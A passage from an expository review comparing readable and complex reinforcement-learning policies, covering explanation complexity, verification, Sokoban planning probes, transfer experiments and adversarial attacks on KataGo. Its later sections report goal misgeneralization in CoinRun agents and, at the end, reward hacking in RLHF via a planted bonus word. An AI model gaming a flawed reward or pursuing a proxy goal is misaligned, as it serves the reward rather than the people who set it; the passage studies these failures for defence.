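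The same method gives a much more readable result on Lunar Lander, where the inputs are physical quantities. One path through the tree fires the main engine if the lander is falling, isn't rotating too far in one direction, and is falling faster than a second threshold. This path is as long as the *Ms. Pac-Man* one, and the difference in what a reader learns comes entirely from the inputs.

These studies support only the claim that people can trace a very small model more easily than a larger one. None of them asked people to find a fault in a policy, which an inspector would have to do.

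### How hard it is to compute an explanation

A person who can't read a policy might ask a computer to explain it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation such explanations require for different kinds of model. It considers models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

Suppose a car's policy is to brake if there is an obstacle, or if the road is wet and the car is going fast. The car is now going slowly on a wet road with an obstacle ahead, so it brakes. An inspector could ask four things:

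- What is the smallest change that would have stopped it braking? Removing the obstacle is enough.
- What is the smallest set of facts that settles the decision? The obstacle alone does, whatever the road and the speed.
- Does a particular set of facts settle it? "The road is wet" does not, because a slow car with no obstacle wouldn't brake.
- If we know only that the road is wet, in what share of cases does the car brake? It brakes in three of the four combinations of obstacle and speed.

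With three yes-or-no facts, anyone can answer these questions by listing the eight possible situations, but with 30 facts there are over a billion. The table shows how the difficulty grows for larger models. "Easy" means a known method always finishes in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the problems marked hard, nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

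| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest set that settles the decision | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Does this set settle it? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Share of cases | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

For a decision tree, a computer can find the fewest facts that would have to change to produce a different action. It starts at the leaves and works up, using the results from each node's children to calculate the fewest changes needed at that node. For a full tree of depth 10, this takes one pass over 2,047 nodes. For a linear model, the computer reverses the facts that support the decision, strongest first, until the decision changes. A neural network has no such shortcut in general, because the effect of one fact can depend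 on all the others.

The results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain, but they don't rank trees against linear models. Finding the smallest set of facts behind a decision is easy for a linear model but hard for a tree, whereas counting cases is easier for the tree. Counting is less of a problem for linear models than the table suggests, because a computer can approximate the share efficiently, which isn't possible for networks under standard assumptions. Barceló and colleagues also show, under a further assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for limited-precision networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

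Later work has complicated this ranking. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines which inputs a model needs across all situations, rather than for one decision. An inspector might want to know, for example, whether a policy ever uses a sensor due to be removed. This is easy to determine for trees, although finding the smallest set of inputs needed for a single decision is hard. For linear models, the single-decision question is easier and the whole-model question is hard.

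A fact's weight in a linear model doesn't always show whether that fact can change the decision. Suppose a policy acts when its score is at least 50, and three facts add 100, 60 and 7 to the score when they are true. The first two can produce scores of 0, 60, 100 or 160. Adding 7 never moves any of these across 50, so the third fact never matters even though its weight isn't zero. With 40 facts, a computer might have to check $2^{39}$ sums, about 550 billion, to find out whether one of them ever matters. For a tree, it can compare every pair of leaves that give different actions and check whether changing only that fact could lead from one to the other. A tree with 1,024 leaves has about 524,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

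*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports a stark contrast between trees and their "seemingly simpler cousins", rule lists, which are harder to explain than trees when their rules combine several conditions. To explain why the tenth rule applied, one has to explain why none of the first nine did, and each of those may have failed for several reasons. Even so, Silva and colleagues' participants found rule lists at least as quick to use as the network.

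The difficulty also depends on how exact the explanation has to be. A computer can quickly find a set of facts that settles a tree's decision and from which none can be removed, but finding the smallest such set is hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a result by Arenas and colleagues that even the first task becomes hard for trees if the facts only have to settle the decision with a given probability. Working out how much could change without altering the decision is also easier for trees and linear models than for neural networks, according to *Even-if Explanations* (2024).

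These results all concern the worst case as models grow. They don't imply that a given network with ten inputs is hard to explain, or that a person would understand the explanation of a given tree. Barceló and colleagues present their measure as a formal counterpart to a subjective idea and don't claim it is the right definition of interpretability. The results matter most to people who want to run such checks automatically on large policies, and give them a good reason to prefer a tree, even one too large to read.

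### Proving what a policy will do

Formal verification goes further than explaining single decisions. It can prove that a policy behaves well in every state that meets the proof's conditions, not only in the states someone tested.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, print in full a learned program that controls the accelerator in a car-racing simulator called TORCS. The car has 29 sensors, but the program uses only two, the car's distance from the centre of the track and the engine speed. If the distance is between −0.011 and 0.011, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.45, and otherwise for 0.39. In other words, it drives faster when the car is in the middle of the track. In both cases it sets the accelerator with a standard formula from control engineering, called a PID controller:

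$$a = 3.54\,e + 0.03 \sum e + 53.39\,\Delta e$$

Here *e* is the target engine speed minus the current speed, the sum covers recent values of *e*, and $\Delta e$ is the change in *e* since the last step.

A passenger would want a driving program to move the accelerator smoothly. An engineer can try to prove that it does with a solver, which is software that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The engineer uses the solver to look for a case where the engine speed barely changes but the accelerator jumps. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the program is smooth in every possible case. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Verma, Murali and colleagues, a solver proved this for a racing program in 0.49 seconds.

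The program is simple enough to show roughly how such a proof works. Suppose the engine-speed reading changes by at most $\delta$ per step, the sum covers the last five readings, and each branch calculates all its errors from its own target. From one step to the next, the first term then changes by at most $3.54\delta$, the second by $0.03 \times 5\delta = 0.15\delta$, and the third by $53.39 \times 2\delta = 106.78\delta$. If the car also crosses the 0.011 line, the target changes by 0.06, which adds another $3.54 \times 0.06 + 0.03 \times 5 \times 0.06 \approx 0.22$. The total change is therefore at most

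$$110.47\,\delta + 0.22$$

With $\delta$ = 0.001, the accelerator can't change by more than about 0.33 in one step. The calculation also shows that two thirds of this maximum comes from the switch between targets, so an engineer who wanted the car to drive more smoothly would change the switch first.

The proof is short because two branches give only four combinations of previous and current branch. In each combination, the accelerator depends on the readings through sums and products. In a common type of network, each unit outputs its weighted sum, or zero if that sum is negative. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the calculation also consists of sums, but 100 units have up to $2^{100}$ such combinations. Good solvers rule out most of them without checking each one, though the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. Verma, Murali and colleagues considered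 their racing network too large for the solvers of the time.

Smoothness concerns the program alone, so the proof doesn't show that the car stays on the road or how it would do on a new track. To prove something about the outcome, the engineer has to describe the environment to the solver too. Bastani and colleagues did this for their toy version of Pong, whose rules fit into a few equations. The solver found a starting position from which their tree lost. They saw that the tree chose a clearly bad action there and added a test at the top to handle that case. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. An engineer who finds such a case in a network can retrain it, but can't simply insert a line that corrects the mistake without changing anything else.

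People can verify particular trees and programs quickly, but it is hard to say how much faster trees are to verify than networks. Published speed comparisons use different solvers for the two, and the policies often differ in size, so the difference in time partly reflects the software and the size of the policies. A fairer comparison would use one solver to prove the same property for a tree and a network that earn the same return. The results on explanation make a large advantage for trees plausible, since checking whether given facts settle a decision is itself a small verification problem, and it is easy for trees and hard for networks.

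### A fault in Pong

The best-known case of a readable policy exposing a fault comes from Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Researchers have used the Atari version as a test for over a decade, and trained networks routinely win 21 to 0, the maximum score. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built agents that decide in readable stages. The agent first lists the objects on the screen, then calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and then uses a decision tree to choose an action from those relations.

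When the researchers read the tree, they saw that it moved the agent's paddle based on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The agent had learned a shortcut that works only against this opponent, a simple program that follows the ball up and down. The opponent's paddle therefore shows roughly where the ball is.

The agent's perfect score gave no reason to suspect that it relied on the opponent's position instead of the ball's. A researcher with an ordinary network could have found the fault by hiding the opponent's paddle, but only after thinking of that test. In the tree, the fault was visible because the opponent's position appeared where anyone who knows the game would expect the ball's. It was also simple to fix. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use and retrained it, so that it had to follow the ball.

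The problem was noticeable largely because the tree's inputs were readable. If the tree had tested "feature 12", as in the *Ms. Pac-Man* studies, nobody would have noticed anything strange. The case shows only that such a discovery is possible. To measure how reliably readers find faults, researchers would have to plant faults in a number of policies and count how many of them readers miss.

### Reading a network from the inside

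People who defend complicated policies can point to growing success in working out what networks do internally. The most detailed work on a reinforcement-learning agent is on one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull boxes, and pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible, so good play requires planning ahead.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban well without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game's rules. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. This suggested that it was planning, but a network might behave that way for other reasons. Two studies from 2025 looked for a plan inside networks of this design.

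In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues guessed that a plan would have to record two things for each square of the board: whether the worker will step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box will leave it and in which direction. They then trained probes, small linear models that try to read this information from the network's internal activity at that square. The probes succeeded, often many moves before the worker acted. The plan they read became more accurate when the network had extra computing time.

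A probe can detect information that the network contains but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore wrote a different plan into the network's activity, in the form the probes had identified. In levels with a short route and a long one, they could make the agent take the long route, which it would normally avoid. This is strong evidence that the plan guides the agent's moves.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a network, with more than a million weights, builds its plan. Part of the network's memory consists of maps of the board, some of which each represent one direction. High activity at a square on the "up" map means that a box there will move up. Small grids of weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. When a path runs into a wall, negative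 activity spreads back along it and erases its last steps, so that another route can replace them. The network had therefore learned a form of search that works from both ends and backtracks.

This offers much more than reading a tree usually does. It explains why the network acts as it does and shows what the agent plans to do before it moves, so an overseer could stop a bad plan early. Engineers built no planner into this network, but training produced one, so one can't tell from how a policy was trained whether it computes a plan.

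However, the explanation took a lot of work, whereas Delfosse and colleagues could see the fault in their Pong agent by reading its tree. Two overlapping teams of specialists produced the Sokoban explanation six years after the first network of this kind, and it covers only that game. Sokoban is also unusually convenient for such research because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, the rules are local, and people know in advance what a plan should look like. A language model's policy has none of these advantages.

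Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partly reverse-engineered the network. They can describe how it represents and extends routes, but they can't reduce all its weights to a program that could replace it. Their account is enough to show that the network plans, but not enough to prove that it never does some particular thing, because an unexplained part might matter only in levels that nobody has tried.

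## Whether simple policies hold up better in new conditions

A Mountain Car policy might face a starting position that didn't come up in training but easily could have. It might also face a change that training never included, such as a steeper valley or a broken sensor. Short policies have a theoretical advantage with new starting positions, but no comparable theorem covers changes like these, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

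### A guarantee for short policies

Suppose engineers train a policy in *n* environments drawn independently from a large collection, such as 10,000 mazes from a maze generator, and scale the returns so that each lies between 0 and 1. The policy's observed return is its average over the training mazes, and its true return is its average over all the mazes the generator could produce. The observed return tends to be higher than the true return because training selects a policy for its success in those particular mazes, and some of that success is luck.

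Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a limit on this effect for learned models in general. For policies, it means that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$\text{observed return} - \text{true return} \le \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *L* is the policy's description length in bits, measured with a prefix code.

*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) starts its proof with a single policy chosen before anyone sees the training mazes. The chance that this policy's observed return exceeds its true return by a margin of $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The paper then allows each policy of *L* bits a failure probability of $2^{-L}\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ equal to $2^{-L}\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the formula. In a prefix code, the values of $2^{-L}$ for all policies add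 up to at most 1, so the chance that any policy's observed return exceeds its true return by its margin or more is at most $\delta$. Longer policies get a wider margin because there are more of them, which makes it more likely that one does well by luck.

With 10,000 mazes and $\delta$ = 0.05, a 200-bit policy has a limit of

$$\sqrt{\frac{138.6 + 3.0}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.08$$

If a policy that takes 200 bits to describe averages a return of 0.90 over 10,000 training mazes, engineers can be 95% confident that its true return is at least 0.81. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 3.2 million bits to describe, and the limit on how far its true return could fall below its training average is about 10.5. That limit gives no information, because returns lie between 0 and 1 and no shortfall can exceed 1. With 10,000 mazes, the limit reaches 1 at about 28,850 bits, or roughly 900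 weights. The large network would need about 157 million mazes to get the same guarantee as the 200-bit policy.

The engineers must fix the code used to measure a policy's length before they see the training mazes, because a code chosen afterwards could make whatever network training produced look short. The formula also covers only the difference between the two returns, so a short policy can still do badly on both. For example, "always push right" is a very short policy for Mountain Car, and it fails as badly from new starting positions as from old ones.

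### Why large networks may still be reliable

The network with 100,000 weights might lose almost nothing in new mazes. The formula's upper limit is too high to rule out a large loss, but that isn't evidence that one occurs.

The limit also depends on how short a description of the network engineers can find, and 32 bits per weight is wasteful. Wilson notes that they can compress a trained network and use the size of the compressed file instead. Researchers have obtained informative guarantees this way for models with billions of parameters, because those models fit their data well and compress to small files. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a guarantee for one class of networks that depends on the size of the weights, not their number. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply a related method to robots. They treat each training environment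 as one sample and train policies, including neural policies for grasping objects, to make the guarantee as good as possible. They also tested the approach on a real drone flying among obstacles.

Description length seems to matter even when all the candidates are large networks. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate how much information a network takes from its training data. They train it on a growing share of the data, and at each stage they count the bits needed to encode the next batch of labels using the network's predictions. They then subtract the bits the fully trained network would need for the same labels. On two standard collections of small photographs, the remainder had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images. This is only indirect evidence about policies, because the networks labelled photographs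 and did not act in an environment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether simplicity explains the success of large networks at all.

Wilson recommends using a flexible model with a bias towards simple solutions. In one demonstration, Wilson fitted data with three polynomials, one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with each higher power. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others on every problem, with little data or a lot. It could bend when the data required it and otherwise stayed nearly straight. This suggests that someone who wants a reliable policy can keep the network and penalise its complexity, although a policy that people can read still has to be short.

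The guarantee doesn't apply when conditions change, because both averages come from the same collection of environments. The one-line Mountain Car rule has a limit of about 0.08 over random starting positions. The rule fails when the velocity sensor is reversed, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the collection didn't include cars with reversed sensors.

### Race tracks

The best-known evidence that short policies still work in new conditions comes from TORCS, a car-racing simulator. In 2018 Verma, Murali and colleagues trained networks on one track each, used them to train short programs, and tested both on unfamiliar tracks. The networks were faster on their training tracks, but they all crashed on the new ones, while all the programs finished.

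In a larger experiment in 2019, Verma and colleagues trained 25 programs and 25 networks on each of five tracks and ran them on the other four. Most of the programs finished in 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test track, while most of the networks finished in only 2. But 5 of those 10 pairings involved training on the two hardest tracks, where 68% and 92% of the networks crashed even on the track they had trained on, so their crashes on other tracks are weak evidence about transfer. For the other three training tracks, most of the programs finished in 5 of the 12 pairings and most of the networks in 2.

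The programs also started from a hand-written controller that never crashed but took 313 seconds for a lap that a trained network finished in 79. When Verma and colleagues started from a trained network instead, the programs failed on several tracks. Some of the programs' safety may therefore have come from the person who wrote the first controller.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs in the 2018 study survived because they drove slowly. A car that never had to brake in training is likely to leave the road at the first sharp bend, whatever form its policy takes. To test this, they retrained networks with a more cautious reward. At each moment the agent receives

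$$\beta V \cos\theta - |V \sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where *V* is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$, and Rajabpour and colleagues lowered it to 0.5. For a car on the centre line, the original reward makes extra speed worthwhile as long as the car points less than 45° away from the track's direction. With the cautious reward, the limit is about 27°, so the agent has more reason to slow down in bends.

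The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The programs and the original networks are from 2018, and there are three of each per training track. For the cautious networks, the brackets show how many finished out of those that had learned the training track.

| Track | Programs | Original networks | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
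| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Changing one number in the reward therefore removed most of the networks' disadvantage. However, only 13 of 30 training runs learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. Engineers can discard a network that fails on its training track before trying it elsewhere, so these failures mainly waste computing time. Three or four of the 13 cautious networks that learned G-Track-1 then crashed elsewhere, which is more worrying because engineers could not have predicted it from the training results.

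Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would crash too if they were better at maximising the original reward. Nobody has tested this by training a faster program, but the 2019 results fit the conjecture. Verma and colleagues also trained decision trees, which drove faster than the programs on all five training tracks. The trees transferred to new tracks better than the networks but less well than the programs. If the conjecture is right, the programs were safe partly because they did poorly at maximising the original reward. A designer can get the same caution more dependably by rewarding it directly.

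### Larger grids

Rajabpour and colleagues also revisited tasks in which an agent called Karel moves around a grid, for example to climb a staircase or escape from a maze. Researchers train policies on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 squares and test them on grids of 100 × 100. In earlier work by Trivedi and colleagues, programs performed much better than networks on the larger grids.

However, the programs and the networks had different inputs. A program could check only a few facts about its surroundings, such as whether the square ahead was clear. One of the networks received the entire grid, which had 64 or 144 squares in training and 10,000 in the test. A rule like "follow the wall on your right" works in a maze of any size, but it is harder to learn from a picture of the whole maze than from the squares next to the agent.

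An agent with a purely local view can't tell, halfway along a staircase, whether it is going up or down, because it sees the same thing either way. Trivedi and colleagues had tried to solve this with a network with a learned memory. Rajabpour and colleagues instead gave a plain network one extra input, its own last action. The table shows average returns on the 100 × 100 grids, where 1 is the maximum.

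| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Network, local view and learned memory | Network, local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The plain network solved four of the five tasks perfectly in all 30 training runs, while the programs did so on two. No method worked on Harvester, where the plain network reached only 0.59 even on the small grid.

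Having fewer inputs was not enough by itself. The network with a learned memory had the same local view but still failed on the large grids, and on StairClimber it averaged only 0.13 on the small grid. It seems to have been too hard to train. The experiment counts against the idea that policies must be programs to transfer, but it doesn't show that large networks transfer well, because the plain network that succeeded had a hidden layer of just 32 units. If anything, it supports the view that simplicity is a proxy for something else, since the successful network and the successful programs both had few inputs.

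### Parking, and a maze that needs a queue

In a third task, the agent has to drive out of a parking space between two cars. The gap is 12 to 13.5 units long in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The programmatic policy is a short list of modes with a rule for leaving each one. For example, the car drives forwards and left until it is close to the car in front, then backwards and right, and repeats this until it is out of the space.

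Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 such programs and 15 networks and tested each from 100 starting positions. Both kinds did badly in the tighter spaces.

| | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in training conditions | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Perfect in training conditions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Perfect in tighter spaces | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

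The networks are slightly ahead on average success in the tighter spaces. However, of the policies that were perfect in training, both programs stayed perfect in the tighter spaces and none of the six networks did. The programs are therefore clearly better for an engineer who would deploy only policies that were perfect in training, although two programs are very few to base a conclusion on.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on tasks that require data structures such as a stack or a queue, which are hard for networks to learn to use from examples. To illustrate this, they built a maze with so few walls that an agent can't rely on following them and has to remember where it has been. A search system built around a language model with 32 billion parameters wrote and revised Python programs for this task. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook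 method that explores squares in order of their distance from the start and keeps a queue of squares still to visit. The program solved every test maze, at both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 squares. Networks with a learned memory averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

This demonstration is weaker than it looks. The winning program reads the position of every wall and of the goal and plans the whole route before moving, but Rajabpour and colleagues describe a task in which the agent senses only the squares around it. The program thus had far more information, and they criticise the earlier grid experiments for unequal inputs. The result also comes from a single run of the search system. Still, their expectation is reasonable. Breadth-first search takes a few lines in a language that already has queues, and those lines are correct for a maze of any size, while a network has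 to learn from scratch how to store and retrieve squares.

### Walking without sensors

The simplest policies by the measure of feedback don't observe the state at all. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built one for walking robots. Each joint follows a wave that the engineers can compute in advance:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

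Here $q_i$ is the target position of joint *i*, $a_i$ is the size of the swing, $b_i$ is its midpoint, and $\varphi_i$ shifts its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the leg swings forward and at another while it pushes against the ground. A search procedure tries different values and keeps those that produce the highest return. The policy has about a dozen adjustable numbers, and the best network in the comparison has about 27,000 times as many.

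In simulation, the network usually scored much higher than the oscillators. On HalfCheetah, the running robot, it scored 10,538 and the oscillators 2,400. The oscillators won only on Swimmer, by 356 to 240. Raffin and colleagues then interfered with one of the sensors by adding noise or by fixing its reading at zero or a large value. The network's performance fell quickly, while the oscillators performed as before because they don't use the sensor. Pushing the robots in random directions did reduce the oscillators' performance, because they observe nothing and so can't correct for a loss of balance.

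A network trained with noise on the sensor from the start learned to ignore that sensor and became much less sensitive to it. The sensor wasn't necessary for walking, but a network trained without noise had come to depend on it. The noise-trained network was as large as the fragile one, which is good evidence that the number of inputs a policy relies on matters more here than its length.

Raffin and colleagues trained both the network and the oscillators in simulation, then ran them without further adjustment on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, with springs in its joints. The network's average speed dropped from 0.81 metres per second to 0.04, and the oscillators' from 0.55 to 0.36, which was still the fastest walk anyone had recorded for that robot. The network had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only because the simulation left out some of the motors' behaviour. On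 the real robot, such commands can also damage the motors.

Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulated robot's properties during training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network trained with them would have walked. The oscillators were smooth because they were designed to follow a sine wave. Other short policies can be jerky, as the small tree was in the pole-balancing project described earlier, even though the network there was smooth. The oscillators also rely on a standard low-level controller that reads the joint positions and turns targets into forces. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the robot, but a fault in its readings could affect the oscillators as well. Engineers have also met the gap between simulation and real use with controllers for video streaming.

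### When the simpler rule is the wrong one

In the walking experiments, the simple policy at least had the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents for which a simple rule earned full reward in training but was wrong afterwards. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right in every training level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

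The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage.

In training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. "Go right" is simpler because the agent doesn't have to recognise a coin or work out how to reach it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, and compares it with a rule that picks at random among three ways of moving right. The rule got the coin 55.5% of the time, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

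Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other experiments. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Other agents were rewarded for opening chests and trained in levels with few keys and many chests. When keys were plentiful, these agents collected far more than they could use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features of the environment or provides more frequent feedback than the real goal.

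These agents were all large networks that played from screen images, so the experiments don't compare short policies with long ones. But they do show a risk in preferring short ones. A designer who looked for the shortest policy with a full training score in CoinRun would choose "go right", and a penalty on length would also favor that policy during training. The guarantee for short policies would apply to it too, but only over levels with the coin at the right. Removing inputs isn't always safe either, because designers have to know which ones the task depends on. Hiding the opponent's paddle from the Pong agent forced it to follow the ball, but a CoinRun agent that couldn't see coins could only learn to go right.

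Varying the training levels helped more than any change to the policy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. When the coin's position varies, "go right" sometimes misses it, so that policy no longer earns the full reward and its simplicity is no longer an advantage. Some tasks require more variety than others. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a region near the corner, and the agents kept relying on its usual location until that region was quite large.

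### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, combines a large network with a search through possible future moves, and it plays the board game far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

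The adversary loses to amateur Go players. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo responds to the danger too late to save the ring. Human experts have learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs. An amateur who knows about the trick can easily avoid it.

Before this, Wang and colleagues had found a cruder attack that worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. They blocked this attack with a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, but a new adversary trained against the protected program learned the attack on rings.

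In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had begun adding hand-written ring positions to its training games. For the second, they trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer, in case the original type of network was causing the weakness. The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had been trained on, but newly trained adversaries beat each defence.

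| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
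| Transformer network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks require more computation, and extra search sometimes helped a lot. The long-ring attack won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps per move. But most of the successful attacks used variations of the same trick, which a person would recognise after seeing it once. These results cover networks up to May 2024. KataGo has released stronger ones since, including two in March and April 2026, but their strength in ordinary games doesn't show whether they resist such attacks.

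The Go results show that a complicated policy can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that a beginner could avoid. They don't show that a simpler policy would be safer, because nobody has a short program that plays Go nearly as well. The adversary's strategy is simple, but its policy is also a trained network with a search procedure.

Since the transformer failed in the same way, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so in ordinary training it rarely meets an opponent that plays very differently, and never one that would deliberately build such a strange position. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) found some support for this explanation in a card game. Its agents trained mainly against earlier versions of themselves, but one training recipe kept more games against fixed opponents with very different styles. Agents trained with that recipe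 did best against all four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models), but finished near the bottom when the trained agents played one another. Another recipe that differed in only one training setting did worse against every outside opponent.

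## Whether flat optima protect against reward hacking

Using one particular word more often shouldn't make a language model's writing much better. If it greatly raises the model's reward, the reward probably has a flaw that the model is exploiting. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* starts from this intuition. Good writing depends on many choices at once, so real improvement should come gradually. A policy at a sharp optimum, which earns far more reward than slightly different policies, is therefore suspect even if nobody has identified a flaw in the reward.

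### Flatness and description length

Flatness is related to simplicity because the weights of a flat policy can be written with fewer digits. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and moving it by 0.1 in either direction barely changes the reward. An engineer can then divide the range into 10 intervals and record only which one the weight falls in, which takes about 3.3 bits. If the weight can move by only 0.001, recording it takes 1,000 intervals and about 10 bits. For the Mountain Car network with 67,331 weights, the difference is about 450,000 bits. Networks at flat optima tend to do better on new data, and researchers often attribute this to their shorter descriptions, which allow stronger guarantees about that performance.

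A flat network still has just as many weights, though, and is no easier to read. Its flatness also depends partly on how its weights are scaled. For example, a tiny network that computes *a* × max(0, *bx*) gives the same output with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 as with *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.01. But adding 0.01 to *b* raises a positive output by 1% in the first version and doubles it in the second, so the second is much sharper even though the two behave identically.

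### A planted bonus word

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* gives the hypothetical example of a philosophy department that collects all its ratings from the university's Nietzsche society, so the reward model learns to overvalue the word "Nietzsche".

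The experiment imitates this with a program that rates how positive a text sounds. Its scores normally run from −0.5 to 0.5, but any text containing "Nietzsche" gets 1.0. The experimenter trained 100 copies of GPT-2 small to continue the phrase "Of the existential philosophers," using ordinary RLHF for 50 and the new method for the other 50.

At each position in the text, the new method checks only the model's most probable word, because checking every word would take too long and a word that hacks the reward tends to become the most probable one anyway. The method then estimates the word's advantage, which is how much more reward it leads to than a word drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. A word with a slightly higher advantage than usual becomes more likely, as in ordinary training. If its advantage is far above average, measured in standard deviations, the method adds a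 push to make the word less likely.

This push is stronger for words that the model already uses often. Suppose one word leads to a reward of 1 and all others to 0. If the model picks that word 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.1, so the word's advantage is 0.9. If the model picks it 90% of the time, the advantage is only 0.1. A large advantage is therefore more suspicious when the word is frequent. When the model almost always picks the same word, the ordinary update shrinks to zero and the penalty dominates.

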